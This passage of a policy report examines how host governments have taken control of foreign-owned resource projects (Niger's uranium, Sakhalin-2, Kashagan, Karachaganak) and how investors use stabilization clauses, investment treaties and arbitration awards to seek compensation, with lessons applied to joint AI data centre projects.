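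Niger now had the mine and a stock of uranium concentrate, the powder that mines sell, but it could not easily make money from either. On September 23, 2025, a tribunal at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body, ordered Niger not to sell or transfer the uranium or help anyone else do so. Orano's *The ICSID Arbitral Tribunal Opposes the Sale by the State of Niger* reports that the tribunal also asked for Courmo's release.

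In late November a convoy left Arlit with about 1,000 tonnes of uranium, bound for the port of Lomé in Togo. Orano called the shipment a breach of the order. In the version of its statement filed with French regulators (2025), it reserved the right to bring criminal proceedings against third parties who took the material. The convoy stopped at Niamey, the capital, and the uranium has been at the airport there since. In January 2026 an armed group attacked near the site.

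Six months after the convoy set out, Hessoun reported that Niger had exported no uranium since the nationalization. More than 1,800 tonnes, worth about $380 million, remained in the country. The mining minister, Ousmane Abarchi, complained in May that the lawsuits were close to harassment and acknowledged that they were blocking sales. General Abdourahamane Tiani, who leads the government, had offered in February to return about 95 tonnes as Orano's share, but no agreement followed.

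Several buyers may be willing to take the risk. *Uranium du Niger : la Roumanie se positionne pour un tiers du stock* (Noude, 2026) cites press reports that a Romanian company wanted a third of the airport stock, that the Russian state group Rosatom had agreed to buy about 1,000 tonnes, and that Niger had discussed trading uranium to Iran for electricity generators. On October 1, 2026, Abarchi met with two Rosatom companies, Uranium One and TENEX, to review planned mining projects. Amoussou reported the next day that about 1,000 tonnes were still for sale.

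The tribunal cannot enforce its order in Niger, so it could not stop the convoy from leaving the mine. If the order works, it does so by making buyers afraid of being sued in their own countries. It is uncertain how much of the delay comes from the order, because Niger is landlocked and has fallen out with both Benin and Togo, so it might have struggled to ship the uranium anyway. Niger has so far gained far less from the seizure than the market value of what it took. In Thomas and Worrall's condition, r for the host is what it can sell, which for now is close to nothing.

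Even so, the government has not reversed course. On May 18, 2026, it cancelled the 1968 concession at Arlit, citing unpaid surface fees, and set up a state company, TSUMCO, to continue the work. On August 21 it gave TSUMCO a permit for large-scale mining there, according to World Nuclear News' *Niger awards Arlit uranium mining permit to state-owned company* (2026). Niger's rulers seem to value control of the mine for its own sake, whatever it earns.

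Orano has survived the loss comfortably. In the first half of 2024 it set aside 198 million euros (2025 results) to reflect the worsening situation in Niger, and it described the Nigerien companies' contribution to its results in that period as otherwise insignificant. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 2.7 billion euros, slightly up on a year earlier, and its future orders stood at 34.4 billion (Orano, *2026 half-year results in line with annual outlook despite circumstantial production stoppages*, 2026). The company is also looking for uranium elsewhere, and by August 2026 it held 18 exploration permits in Botswana (Traoré, *Uranium : après ses déboires au Niger, Orano décroche 3 permis au Botswana*, 2026). A partner that had put most of its money into one project would not have had as much other business to absorb the loss.

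As in Vernon's theory, Orano was exposed because it could not move the mine. But the mine had been running for half a century, and the bargain had survived many changes in Niger's politics. The coup and the quarrel with France explain the timing of the seizure better than any gradual shift in bargaining power of the kind Vernon described.

### The settlement at Madaouela

Niger treated another foreign uranium company, Canada-based GoviEx, differently. GoviEx had been working since 2007 on Madaouela, a deposit near Arlit. It had spent about 160 million dollars on exploration and studies and published a feasibility study in late 2022, but it had not built a mine when the government withdrew its rights in 2024. GoviEx began an ICSID arbitration that December, and the two sides suspended it a month later to negotiate. In November 2025 GoviEx merged with an Australian-listed company to form Atomic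 Eagle.

The talks led to a mining convention, which the two sides signed in September, according to World Nuclear News' *Agreement clears way for resumption of Niger uranium project* (2026). A new company, owned 60 percent by Atomic Eagle and 40 percent by the state, will hold the permit for an initial ten years, with provisions for renewal. The convention includes stabilization clauses, which protect the project against later changes in law and taxes. Atomic Eagle will drop the arbitration, and the two sides agreed on an initial payment of 5 million dollars within 30 days of signing.

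| | SOMAÏR | Madaouela |
|---|---|---|
| Stage when the state acted | Mine built and operating for decades | Exploration and studies complete, no mine |
| State's share before and after | 36.6 percent, then 100 percent | 40 percent under the new convention |
| Foreign company's position | Lost its shares; arbitration continues | Keeps 60 percent; arbitration to end |
| What the state still needs | Buyers and a route to market | Money and skill to build the mine, then buyers |

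Vernon's theory can explain the difference. Arlit already had a finished mine and a trained workforce. At Madaouela, Niger had only a deposit and a set of studies, and it still needed someone to pay for the mine. Atomic Eagle could withhold that money, so its position was similar to that of an investor before construction, even though it could not recover the 160 million dollars.

Politics may explain as much of the difference. Atomic Eagle is not French, and Niger's rulers did not have half a century of grievances against it. By the summer of 2026 they had also been trying for months to sell SOMAÏR's uranium stockpile, which may have made a cooperative foreign partner more attractive. Two cases are too few to separate these explanations.

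The convention does not settle whether Atomic Eagle will be safe once it has built at Madaouela. The company is still assessing how to develop and fund the project, so it has not yet spent most of the money that would give a later government leverage over it.

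## Taking control by tax, regulation and environmental claims

Niger took SOMAÏR openly, by decree. Other governments have gained control of foreign projects through a series of measures, each of which they could defend as ordinary administration. Regulators delay a permit, tax inspectors reopen past years' tax returns, auditors reject some of the project's costs, and environmental inspectors threaten a fine. Then a state company offers to buy a share, and the difficulties ease after the purchase.

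### How separate measures add up to a change of owner

Suppose a gas project is worth $1 billion to its foreign owner if the government leaves it alone. The government now threatens four measures.

| Threatened measure | Expected cost to the company (millions of dollars) |
|---|---|
| Delaying a permit for a year | 100 |
| Claiming back taxes | 100 |
| Disallowing some of the project's costs | 150 |
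| An even chance of a 400 million fine | 200 |
| **Total** | **550** |

A state company offers 300 million for half of the project, on the understanding that the government will drop all four measures. If the owner refuses, it keeps the whole project, which is worth 450 million under threat. If it accepts, it has 300 million in cash and a half share worth 500 million once the threat is gone, so it sells. The owner would be better off even if it gave the half away, because the half it kept would be worth more than the whole project under threat.

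The offer works because the government can withdraw its own threats. The price can look reasonable to an outsider, and the government may never have to carry them out. A government can put this pressure on any business that needs licences, including an AI company, but the owner of a half-built gas plant has little chance of escaping it.

### When regulation becomes expropriation

UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, defines creeping expropriation as a series of government measures that together destroy nearly all of an investment's value or deprive the investor of control. According to its *Expropriation* (2012), a tribunal should treat the separate acts as parts of one whole. The investor keeps legal title, and the state usually denies taking anything.

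To count as expropriation, a loss of value must be close to total. In *Glamis Gold v. United States*, a mining company challenged measures to protect Native American lands in California. It valued its project at 49.1 million dollars before the measures. The tribunal found that the project was still worth more than 20 million, so there was no expropriation. The owner of the invented gas project, which kept 45 percent of its value, would probably lose too. An owner can therefore have good reason to sell long before its losses are large enough to support a legal claim.

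Loss of control can by itself amount to a taking. The tribunal in *Pope & Talbot v. Canada* listed signs of it, including officials interfering in daily operations, detaining staff, blocking dividends or meddling in the choice of directors. Temporary interference does not ordinarily count, but calling it temporary does not settle the matter. After Iran's revolution, the government appointed "temporary" managers to foreign companies, and a tribunal treated several of these appointments as takings because the owners had no realistic prospect of regaining control.

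Tribunals also ask what the investor could legitimately expect. Methanex, a company whose gasoline additive California banned, lost its case partly because everyone in the business knew that American authorities often restricted chemicals. A specific written promise, such as a stabilization clause, would have strengthened its claim.

Tribunals also consider the purpose of the measure and whether it is proportionate. States owe no compensation for regulating in good faith and without discrimination, even when this is expensive for an investor. Under a 2008 treaty between China and New Zealand, a deprivation of property counts as indirect expropriation only if it is disproportionate to its public purpose. The treaty treats such a finding as particularly likely if the deprivation is discriminatory or breaches a binding written commitment.

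The line is hard to draw partly because tribunals have disagreed about whether the state's motive matters. Some have held that only the effect on the investor counts, while others weigh that effect against the state's reasons. Older treaties give them little help. Zhu, a legal scholar, cites a UN survey that found only 5 percent of bilateral investment treaties signed before 2010 specified criteria. The facts are often just as unclear, because an investor may have broken the rules and the government may also want the investor's shares. If the investor then sells, its signature makes the transfer look voluntary.

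### Sakhalin-2 in 2006

Sakhalin-2 is an oil and gas project off Russia's Pacific coast. Until the end of 2006, foreign companies owned all of it. Shell held 55 percent, and the Japanese trading houses Mitsui and Mitsubishi held 25 and 20 percent. They worked under a production-sharing agreement signed in 1994, under which they paid for development, recovered their costs from the oil and gas, and only then divided the profit with the state.

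This makes the state bear part of any cost overrun. If a field yields $2 billion a year for cost recovery, the companies recover a $10 billion investment in five years and a $20 billion one in ten. The higher cost makes the state wait five more years for its share of the profit, although it did not decide how to build the project.

In July 2005, Shell reached a preliminary deal to give Gazprom, Russia's state gas company, 25 percent of Sakhalin-2 in exchange for half of a gas field in Siberia. A week later Shell raised its cost estimate for Sakhalin-2 to $22 billion, and Gazprom walked out of the talks. State regulators pressured the project for months in 2006 and threatened to revoke a key environmental permit, according to The Moscow Times' *Gazprom Takes Control of Sakhalin-2*. The project was then about 80 percent complete, and its operator warned that the inspections could delay the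 first exports, planned for 2008.

In December the three owners agreed to sell Gazprom half of their holdings for 7.45 billion dollars in cash, which gave it 50 percent plus one share. Shell got no Siberian field in return this time. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie had recently valued the whole project at 17.5 billion dollars, so Gazprom paid about 15 percent less than the 8.75 billion that half would be worth. Analysts called the price fair. Gazprom had never produced liquefied natural gas (LNG), and Shell stayed on as an adviser.

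| Partner | Before the 2006 deal | After the 2006 deal | After the 2022 decree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gazprom | none | 50% plus one share | 50% plus one share |
| Shell | 55% | 27.5% minus one share | left the project |
| Mitsui | 25% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Mitsubishi | 20% | 10% | 10% |

Russia had reasonable grounds for complaint. It had signed the agreement in the 1990s, when it was short of money and investors, and rising costs kept delaying its share of the profit. The environmental complaints were also real. Campaigners had objected for years to the damage pipeline construction did to salmon rivers and to the risk to endangered gray whales that feed off Sakhalin.

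But a change of shareholders does not repair damage to rivers. On the day of the sale, a Gazprom official promised that the partners would "solve all ecological problems together", and the project shipped its first LNG in March 2009. If the damage had been serious enough to stop construction, it should have remained so under any owner. Russia could also have disputed the costs without demanding a majority. The regulators probably had violations to enforce, but the outcome fits a campaign for control much better than a campaign to protect the environment.

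### The 2022 decree and the partners who stayed

After Russia invaded Ukraine, Shell announced in March 2022 that it would leave Russia, and it began talks with possible Indian and Chinese buyers for its stake in the venture. On June 30, President Vladimir Putin ordered the whole venture transferred from its Bermuda-registered company to a new Russian one. The Kremlin denied that this was nationalization.

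The foreign partners had a month to request the same percentages in the new company, and the government could refuse them. If a partner dropped out, the government would sell its stake to a Russian buyer and put the money into a frozen account. JPT's *Russia Takes Over the Sakhalin-2 LNG Project, Squeezing Shell* explains that environmental and technical audits could then reduce the payout. Environmental claims had also helped to force the sale in 2006.

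Mitsui and Mitsubishi accepted the new terms and kept their stakes of 12.5 and 10 percent. They lost much of the protection for those shares, because a Moscow court would now settle disputes and the Russian government would control any sale. Japan had a strong reason to want them to stay, since Sakhalin-2 supplied 8 percent of its LNG and the head of Tokyo Gas said that the country could not fully replace Russian gas on the open market. A Japanese official told the *Financial Times* that Japan was staying even if the new company had to pay extra taxes.

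Shell refused the shares but could not choose who bought its stake. In April 2023 the Russian government authorized the gas company Novatek to buy it for 94.8 billion roubles, more than $1 billion. At the price per share Gazprom paid in 2006, when the project was unfinished, the stake would have been worth about $4.1 billion. The decree accounts for only part of the difference, because the war and sanctions had also changed the value of Russian assets.

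Russian media reported that Putin would even let Shell take the money for its shares abroad. In *Novatek is taking over Shell's assets in Sakhalin*, Rudnik (2023) considered this unprecedented compared with how Russia had treated other departing Western companies. Rudnik thought the Kremlin feared new European restrictions on Russian LNG if Novatek got the shares for next to nothing. Thomas and Worrall modelled this restraint, in which a host state holds back for fear of what it would lose later.

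### Kashagan and the sulfur fine

Kashagan, in the Kazakh part of the Caspian Sea, is one of the largest oil discoveries of recent decades, but it is very difficult to develop because the oil is under high pressure and contains poisonous hydrogen sulfide. Production began in 2013, about eight years late, stopped almost at once because pipelines leaked, and resumed in 2016.

Kazakhstan is both a regulator of the Kashagan oil field and a partner in it. Its state company KazMunayGas owns 16.88 percent of the consortium. Eni, ExxonMobil, Shell and TotalEnergies own 16.81 percent each, and Chinese and Japanese companies hold the rest. The North Caspian Operating Company (NCOC) runs the field for them.

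The government's main grievance is the 1997 production-sharing agreement. The government told an arbitration tribunal that the consortium was taking 98 percent of the oil revenue left after a modest priority payment to the state. That share includes the recovery of costs, so not all of it is profit. ICIJ's *Behind closed doors, Kazakhstan challenges decades-old deal with $160 billion claim* cites a Kazakh consultancy's estimates, which put oil sales from 2016 to 2023 at 55 billion dollars and the cost of developing and running the field at 86 billion. Kazakhstan received 5.4 billion in those years, of which only 1.1 billion came from profit sharing.

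In 2022, environmental inspectors found more than 1.7 million tonnes of sulfur, a by-product of the oil and gas, at the consortium's processing plant. They said its permit allowed 730,000 tonnes. In early 2023 they demanded a penalty of about 2.3 trillion tenge, worth 5.4 billion dollars at the time and about 4.9 billion by July 2026.

NCOC called the fine a "naked cash grab". It argued that each annual permit covered only the sulfur produced in that year, and that nobody had told it the permit limited the total stockpile. It also blamed a late rail link and accused regulators of deliberately blocking sulfur exports until August 2022. But an internal Eni presentation from early 2017 weakens this defence. In it, Eni calculated that the stockpile would exceed the permit by 1.4 million tonnes by the end of 2018 if nobody removed it, and warned of "severe penalties".

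In January 2025 an arbitration tribunal ordered Kazakhstan to prevent enforcement of the fine. That August a Kazakh court cancelled the original demand because of procedural faults, and the authorities issued a new one. The regional court in Atyrau upheld the fine on June 19, 2026, and the Justice Ministry gave NCOC until July 20 to pay.

On July 16, NCOC announced that a tribunal under the rules of the UN's trade law commission (UNCITRAL) had barred Kazakhstan from collecting the fine until the arbitration ended. The ministry replied that a commercial tribunal could not limit the state's public powers. When the deadline passed, it warned NCOC's managing director, Giancarlo Ruiu, of possible administrative and criminal liability, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan's $5 Billion Kashagan Fine Moves Into New Legal Phase* (2026). The foreign shareholders have also brought a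 separate case under investment treaties.

Collection of the fine paused for three weeks in September while a Kazakh court considered NCOC's challenge, and resumed on September 29. On November 27, Forbes.kz's *Суд частично удовлетворил апелляцию NCOC по делу о штрафе* (2026) reported that the regional court had partly granted NCOC's appeal against five of the state bailiff's orders. The dispute over the fine itself continues.

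### Disputed costs at Kashagan and Karachaganak

Kazakhstan also wants to exclude about 20 billion dollars from the costs that Kashagan's investors may recover. Any costs that a tribunal disallows are treated as profit, which the state and the investors share, so the state can gain substantially without changing the contract or taking shares in the project.

In October 2026, Bloomberg reported that arbitrators had rejected about 12 billion of these claims, over spending between 2011 and 2015, because Kazakhstan had filed them too late. The other 8 billion in claims are going ahead. The Times of Central Asia's *Oil Arbitration* notes that the arbitrators did not examine whether the spending in the rejected claims was justified. Wider claims against the investors, which ICIJ put at 160 billion dollars in total, could take until at least 2028 to resolve. They include allegations of inflated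 construction contracts and bribery, which NCOC denies.

Kazakhstan has fought two disputes over costs at Karachaganak, an oil and gas field in the country's northwest. Nearly two decades ago, the authorities made tax claims of about $136 million against BG and Eni and began a full tax audit. Several agencies opened investigations, and prosecutors alleged that the consortium had overstated its recoverable costs by $1.25 billion. According to the Kazakh journalist Oleg Chervinsky, the conflict ended when the consortium agreed to transfer 10 percent of the project to KazMunayGas.

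In the later dispute, Kazakhstan began arbitration in 2023 over costs it said the companies should not have recovered. In 2025 it turned down their offer to settle by financing a gas processing plant, and waited for the ruling. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the tribunal had largely accepted Kazakhstan's argument about unapproved cost overruns and other ineligible expenses.

The amount is not final, and the companies may still appeal. Kazakhstan claimed more than $6 billion, but its legal advisers expect between $2 billion and $4 billion. *Why Kazakhstan Is Not Celebrating Its Multi-Billion-Dollar Win* (Matveev, 2026) describes evidence from Italian criminal cases in which contractors pleaded guilty in 2017 to bribing Kazakh officials. The tribunal also cited Kazakhstan's admission that it had tolerated "corruption and kleptocracy" until 2022. Officials had thus taken bribes to approve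 some of the inflated costs on the state's behalf. Even a justified claim can affect later investment, and Shell's chief executive said after the ruling that it had affected the company's willingness to invest more in Kazakhstan.

### Telling pressure from enforcement

The best evidence of a government's motive is usually what makes it stop pressing a claim. Sakhalin-2's environmental troubles eased when Gazprom became the majority owner, and the earlier tax and criminal claims at Karachaganak ended with a transfer of shares. In the later Karachaganak case, the state asked for money that it said the companies had overcharged, so a tribunal order to repay it would match the complaint.

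Who decides the dispute also matters. Kazakhstan put its cost claims before arbitrators it did not control, and lost a large part of those over Kashagan. With the sulfur fine, it relies on its own courts and rejects the tribunal's order. Those courts have not always sided with the government, since one cancelled the first demand. Still, a government that wants oil companies to honour awards in its favour weakens its position by dismissing an order against it.

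Comparing a penalty with one in a similar case can be revealing. After another inspection in 2022, Kazakh authorities fined NCOC for burning sulfur dioxide without a permit and discharging untreated waste water into the Caspian. The company paid in full, according to Kazinform's *Kashagan oilfield operator NCOC pays KZT12bn worth fine for environmental protection violations*. The fine for storing too much sulfur is about 190 times larger. If the law sets the penalty by weight, a very large stockpile could explain some of the difference, so the difference is a reason for suspicion, not proof.

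One might also check whether a state-owned partner has to pay on the same terms. KazMunayGas was reportedly ready to pay its share of the sulfur fine, but this is weak evidence of fairness, because money that a state company pays to the treasury stays with the state, while the foreign partners would lose theirs.

The timing of the Kashagan fine suggests that Kazakhstan is using it to put pressure on the consortium. The authorities demanded the fine in the same year that they began the much larger arbitration, and in January 2025 President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev told the government to seek "better terms" when extending the country's oil agreements. Yet Eni had seen the danger years earlier. Most likely, the consortium did exceed its permit, and Kazakhstan is pursuing the violation harder because it also wants a better contract. When a partner breaks the rules, the host can lawfully use the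 violation to press it, whatever the host's motives.

At Tengiz, another large Kazakh oilfield, the companies have already built the wells and plant, and the present agreement runs only until 2033. The government may not need a violation to justify asking for more, because it can do so openly as a condition of a new contract. Конырова (2026), in *1:0 в пользу инвесторов?*, mentions press reports of possible terms for an extension, including a one-time payment of about 10 billion dollars and an increase in KazMunayGas's share from 20 to 35 percent.

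## Contracts, treaties and the collection of arbitration awards

A foreign partner that loses a project, or control of it, can claim compensation if the host has broken a contract or treaty and a tribunal the host does not control can hear the case. If the partner wins, it receives an arbitration award, a binding decision that usually orders payment. If the host won't pay, the partner must persuade a court in another country to recognize the award and then to attach the host's property there, which means seizing it for the creditor's benefit. Investors often win awards, but collecting from a government that refuses to pay is much harder.

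### Stabilization clauses

A state can change its own law, so a contract under that law is weak protection against the state. Investors therefore ask for a stabilization clause, which freezes the law applied to an investment or requires the state to compensate the investor if the law changes. Under a freezing clause, a project whose contract was signed when the tax rate was 30 percent keeps paying 30 percent, even if every other company now pays 45. An economic-equilibrium clause lets the new law apply but obliges the state to make up the loss. If a new tax costs the project 50 million dollars a year, the state might cut the project's royalties by the same amount.

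Tribunals have often upheld such clauses but sometimes read them narrowly. Libya had promised Texaco and Standard Oil of California not to alter their oil concessions without their consent, and then nationalized them in 1973 and 1974. In 1977 the arbitrator held that the promise was binding and ordered Libya to resume the contracts. Libya never gave the concessions back, and the companies settled for crude oil worth $152 million.

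Kuwait fared better in its dispute with the American company Aminoil. Aminoil's 1948 concession was to run for sixty years and barred Kuwait from annulling it by legislation, but Kuwait ended it in 1977. In 1982 a tribunal held that a state could give up its right to nationalize only in express terms and for a fairly short period. It found that Kuwait owed compensation but had not broken the clause. The tribunal also observed that Aminoil had accepted repeated increases in Kuwait's share, which had changed the character of the contract. An investor that gives way to each new demand may therefore weaken the clause it relies on.

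Equilibrium clauses leave more room to dispute amounts. The oil company Perenco had contracts with Ecuador that provided for an adjustment if new taxes upset their economics. Ecuador took 50 percent of the extra revenue when oil rose above a reference price, and later 99 percent. In 2014 a tribunal found that the 99 percent levy breached Ecuador's treaty obligations but that the 50 percent levy did not.

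### What an investment treaty promises

An investment treaty between the host and the investor's home state lets the investor sue the host directly, even without a contract. *AI Data Center Buildout* (2026), a guide for investors by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that handles these disputes, cites a UN count of at least 2,608 such agreements in force. Most promise compensation for expropriation, treatment no worse than local or other foreign investors receive, and freedom to move money out of the country. They also promise "fair and equitable treatment", which investors invoke when a government acts arbitrarily or goes back on a specific commitment. Some include an umbrella clause, under which breaking a contract with the investor can also break the treaty.

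Spain's dispute with solar and wind investors shows the value of a specific commitment. In 2007 Spain guaranteed renewable producers a fixed price for the working life of their plants, and the programme attracted about 13 billion euros from abroad. After the financial crisis, the government replaced the guarantee with a return set by the regulator. Investors have brought more than fifty cases and won a large majority of those decided. According to Quinn Emanuel, investors who could point to a decree or promise about their own plant did better than those who relied on the general scheme.

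The investor also has to arrange its treaty protection early. It may invest through a holding company in a country that has a good investment treaty with the host, but a tribunal may reject its claim as an abuse of process if it set up this structure after a dispute became foreseeable.

### Two conventions on enforcement

The ICSID Convention governs the enforcement of awards from ICSID, the World Bank body that hears these disputes. Enforcement of other awards usually depends on the New York Convention of 1958, which has more than 170 member states.

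| | ICSID Convention | New York Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Who can cancel the award | An ICSID annulment committee, on narrow grounds | Courts at the legal seat of the arbitration |
| What a foreign court may check | Only that the award is authentic | A short list of defects, such as an invalid arbitration agreement or a conflict with public policy |
| What a foreign court must enforce | The money owed | The award, unless one of the defects applies |
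| Protection of state property from seizure | Remains | Remains |

ICSID awards are therefore easier to get recognized, but neither convention overrides state immunity, the rule that protects a state's property from foreign courts. Creditors can generally seize property that the state uses for commerce, which may include a cargo of oil for sale, but not property that serves a public function, such as an embassy. State companies are a further obstacle because the law usually treats them as separate from the state and not liable for its debts.

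A creditor may spend years looking for assets to seize. Franz Sedelmayer, a German businessman with an award against Russia, pursued Russian property in several countries for over a decade and recovered only part of what he had won. The delays gave Russia time to move or reclassify assets.

The earlier copper mine example shows how much the collection of awards affects a host's decision. The government received 400 million dollars under the contract and could earn 1,200 million by seizing the mine. The company would then lose 1,600 million in earnings. If the government had to pay that sum in full, it would have a net loss of 400 million. But seizure becomes worthwhile if the government expects to pay less than 800 million, half of the company's loss.

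### ConocoPhillips and the sale of Citgo's parent

ConocoPhillips lost two heavy-oil ventures and an offshore project when Venezuela took over foreign oil interests in 2007. In March 2019 an ICSID tribunal ordered Venezuela to pay the company $8.7 billion, later reduced to $8.5 billion, plus interest. Venezuela applied for annulment, but a committee rejected the application on January 22, 2025, according to ConocoPhillips' *Note 9—Contingencies and Commitments*. Venezuela could no longer challenge the award, nearly eighteen years after the takeover.

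ConocoPhillips had more success at first with a separate contract claim against PDVSA, the state oil company, which produced an award of about 2 billion dollars in 2018. It obtained court orders against PDVSA's oil and terminals in the Dutch Caribbean, through which Venezuela exported much of its oil. Within months PDVSA agreed to pay in instalments, because the seizures had interrupted business it needed to continue. It paid roughly 750 million dollars before stopping in 2019.

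Venezuela's most valuable asset abroad is Citgo, an American refining company it owns through PDVSA. In 2018 another creditor, the Canadian mining company Crystallex, persuaded a Delaware court that Venezuela controlled PDVSA so closely that creditors could collect the state's debts from PDVSA's property. The court then organized an auction of Citgo's parent company on behalf of a long list of creditors. Amber Energy, an affiliate of the investment firm Elliott, won the auction. *Paul Singer's Elliott positioned to win Venezuela's forced sale of Citgo Petroleum* (Blum, 2026) described Amber in January as poised to close the deal.

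At the end of November, the sale was still in dispute. Gold Reserve, a mining company that lost the auction, asked the court to cancel the $5.9 billion sale and reopen the bidding, citing a $12.13 billion bid and Citgo's improved business (Mann, 2026, *Miner Asks US Court to Reopen Citgo Auction*). The US Treasury had also put off any seizure of Citgo until December 18 (Farnetano, 2026, *OFAC frena embargo de Citgo hasta el 18 de diciembre de 2026*). Even the whole $5.9 billion would cover less than 70 percent of ConocoPhillips's ICSID award before interest, and ConocoPhillips has to share the money with the other creditors.

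The company's own government has also limited what the company can collect. US forces captured President Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, and Washington took control of the revenue from Venezuelan oil. By the end of September, sales of oil and small amounts of other goods had brought $12.26 billion into an account that the US Treasury manages. *US returns over $12 billion in oil proceeds to Venezuela* (Lee and Goodman, 2026) reports that almost 99 percent of this money went back to Venezuela, where the US administration wanted it to pay for infrastructure and humanitarian needs. OFAC's *General License No. 52C*, which permits American companies to do business with PDVSA, does not authorize creditors to enforce arbitration awards against PDVSA's property.

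Future investment may give ConocoPhillips better leverage. The Trump administration wants American companies to help revive Venezuela's oil industry, but chief executive Ryan Lance has said that recovering the debt comes before drilling new wells, according to Bloomberg's *ConocoPhillips Wants Venezuelan Payback Before Drilling for Oil* (2026). Offshore Engineer's *Eni's Venezuela Expansion Opens Path to Recover $2.3B Debt* (2026) reports that the Italian company Eni took the opposite approach, improving its chances of recovering what Venezuela owes it by agreeing to expand there. Both companies are bargaining with investment they have not yet made, which Venezuela needs and cannot seize.

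### The Yukos awards

Yukos was Russia's largest private oil company until the government bankrupted it between 2003 and 2006 with huge demands for back taxes. A state company ended up with Yukos's main production unit. In 2014 a tribunal in The Hague ordered Russia to pay 50 billion dollars to three companies that had held most of Yukos's shares. The tribunal found that Russia's main aim had been to bankrupt Yukos and take its assets, not to collect taxes.

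These awards fall under the New York Convention, so Dutch courts could review them. A district court set them aside in 2016 because it found that the tribunal had lacked jurisdiction, but an appeal court reinstated them in 2020. The Supreme Court ended the Dutch litigation on October 17, 2025, when it rejected Russia's last appeal (Rudnik, 2025, *Final verdict in the 'Yukos case'*). By then, interest had increased the debt to more than 65 billion dollars.

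The shareholders first collected some of the debt in June 2024, when they auctioned eighteen Russian drinks trademarks, including Stolichnaya vodka, for 1.6 million euros. By March 2026 they had recovered only about 1.9 million dollars in all (The Moscow Times, *British Court Allows Yukos Shareholders to Pursue Russian Assets*, 2026), or about three cents for every thousand dollars owed.

Far more Russian money is in Western Europe, but other governments have frozen it and have their own plans for it. Euroclear, a securities depository in Brussels, holds most of the Russian central bank's frozen assets, which the central bank values at about 200 billion euros. In February 2026 two of the shareholders asked a Brussels court for permission to seize Russian assets there that served a commercial purpose. The court refused on March 9, and their appeal was still pending in October, according to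 ПРАЙМ's *Экс-акционеры ЮКОСа требуют российские активы в Euroclear* (2026).

The High Court in London ruled on March 2 that the shareholders could enforce the awards in Britain, where more than 25 billion pounds in Russian state assets are reportedly frozen. Jenner & Block's *The Yukos Saga Continues* calls it doubtful that commercial claimants will ever get that money, given the demands for reparations to Ukraine. Russia has appealed. The Court of Appeal ordered it to deposit nearly a million pounds as security because of a "real risk" that it would not pay if it lost, according to Law360's *Russia Must Put Up Security In $50B Yukos Award Suit*.

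| | ConocoPhillips and Venezuela | Yukos shareholders and Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Taking | 2007 | 2003–2006 |
| Main award | 8.5 billion dollars plus interest (2019) | 50 billion dollars (2014) |
| End of the challenge to the award | January 2025 | October 2025 |
| Known collections | About 750 million dollars, on the separate award against PDVSA | About 1.9 million dollars |
| Position in late 2026 | Sale of Citgo's parent in dispute | Enforcement cases continue in several countries |

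### How often states pay

Most states that lose an arbitration pay something. ICSID studied its awards up to the end of 2021 and found that about 90 percent of the damages awards whose outcome it knew ended in voluntary payment or a settlement. The Czech Republic paid 355 million dollars to the broadcaster CME, a heavy burden on its budget at the time. A state that refuses owes more interest each year, risks losing assets abroad and may have to pay more to borrow.

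That figure probably overstates how much money investors receive. A settlement may be for much less than the award, and the study counted awards rather than dollars. If nine states each pay $50 million and a tenth refuses to pay $8.5 billion, the compliance rate is 90 percent, but investors collect about 5 percent of the money.

Some governments that are not under sanctions also refuse to pay awards. A recent index cited by Quinn Emanuel ranked Venezuela, Spain, Russia and Ukraine as the least compliant states. Spain's unpaid awards rose from eight to fifteen in one year and came to at least 1.3 billion dollars. Spain's non-payment is partly due to a conflict of laws. Since the Achmea ruling of 2018, courts in the European Union have been hostile to treaty claims by investors from one member state against another, so creditors have pursued Spain in Australia, Britain and the United States.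 European companies that invested in a joint AI project in another EU country would face the same difficulty.

### Have treaties ended the obsolescing bargain?

Karl Sauvant and Louis Wells argued in *Obsolescence of the Obsolescing Bargain* (2021) that treaties have made it much harder for governments to renegotiate. An investor can now answer a demand for better terms with a treaty claim, so they advised governments to get the contract right at the start.

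Governments that want to keep borrowing and attracting investment have reason to settle arbitration claims. After Germany closed its nuclear plants early in response to the 2011 Fukushima accident, the Swedish company Vattenfall claimed 4.3 billion euros under the Energy Charter Treaty, and Germany settled in 2021 for 1.425 billion. But Venezuela, Russia and Niger seized assets despite the prospect of claims, and most of the seizures that Hajzler and Rosborough counted between 1990 and 2014 came after 2006, when thousands of treaties already existed. Kazakhstan has also used arbitration to press its own claims against investors. Treaties seem to have made rewriting a deal more expensive without ending the practice, and they have the least effect on governments that have already lost access to foreign money.

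Host states object that the treaties also protect bad bargains. If a minister gave up a mine for too little, whether from inexperience or for a bribe, the country must pay compensation based on the profits expected under the generous terms it wants to end. CCSI, an investment research centre at Columbia University, argues that claims can run to billions of dollars and that treaties can undermine legitimate public policy.

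Leaving a treaty is also slow, because many treaties protect existing investments for ten years or more after termination. Huikuri (2022), in *Constraints and Incentives*, argues that the states that were weakest when they signed have the most reason to renegotiate, but can do so only if their bargaining power has grown. So the shift in power that Vernon described may also determine whether a host can change the treaty.

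### Treaty cover for a joint AI project

Data centres fit the usual treaty definitions of an investment well. The law firm Quinn Emanuel lists land, buildings, loans, permits, grid connections and intellectual property among the assets that a treaty may cover. The permits and connections matter because a finished data centre is worth little without electricity. The firm also warns that investors in data centres face the same loss of leverage as investors in mines.

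Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are harder to protect under a treaty. A broad treaty definition might include them as intellectual property or a trade secret, but treaties usually protect investments in the host's territory, and copies of the weights may exist in several countries. A minority partner may also own only shares in the project company, not the weights. If the host copies the weights without touching anyone else's copies, a tribunal may not find an expropriation, because the partners can still use the model. They have lost the ability to keep others from using it, but they would have to show that this loss destroyed nearly all the value of their investment.

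The host would probably also invoke national security. Many modern treaties contain an exception for essential security interests. Some exceptions are self-judging, meaning the state decides what its security requires, and a tribunal may at most ask whether it acted in good faith. Others let the tribunal decide whether the state's measure was necessary.

The outcome of a treaty claim can be uncertain when the state pleads security. India cancelled a satellite contract with the company Devas in 2011, saying that it needed the radio spectrum for military and other public uses, and investors sued under two treaties. One tribunal accepted the security defence for 60 percent of the spectrum and ordered compensation for the rest, while the other rejected the defence altogether. Governments would have an even stronger security argument over a frontier AI model, which has obvious military uses, so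 a partner should not count on a treaty with a broad security exception.

### What a partner government can do

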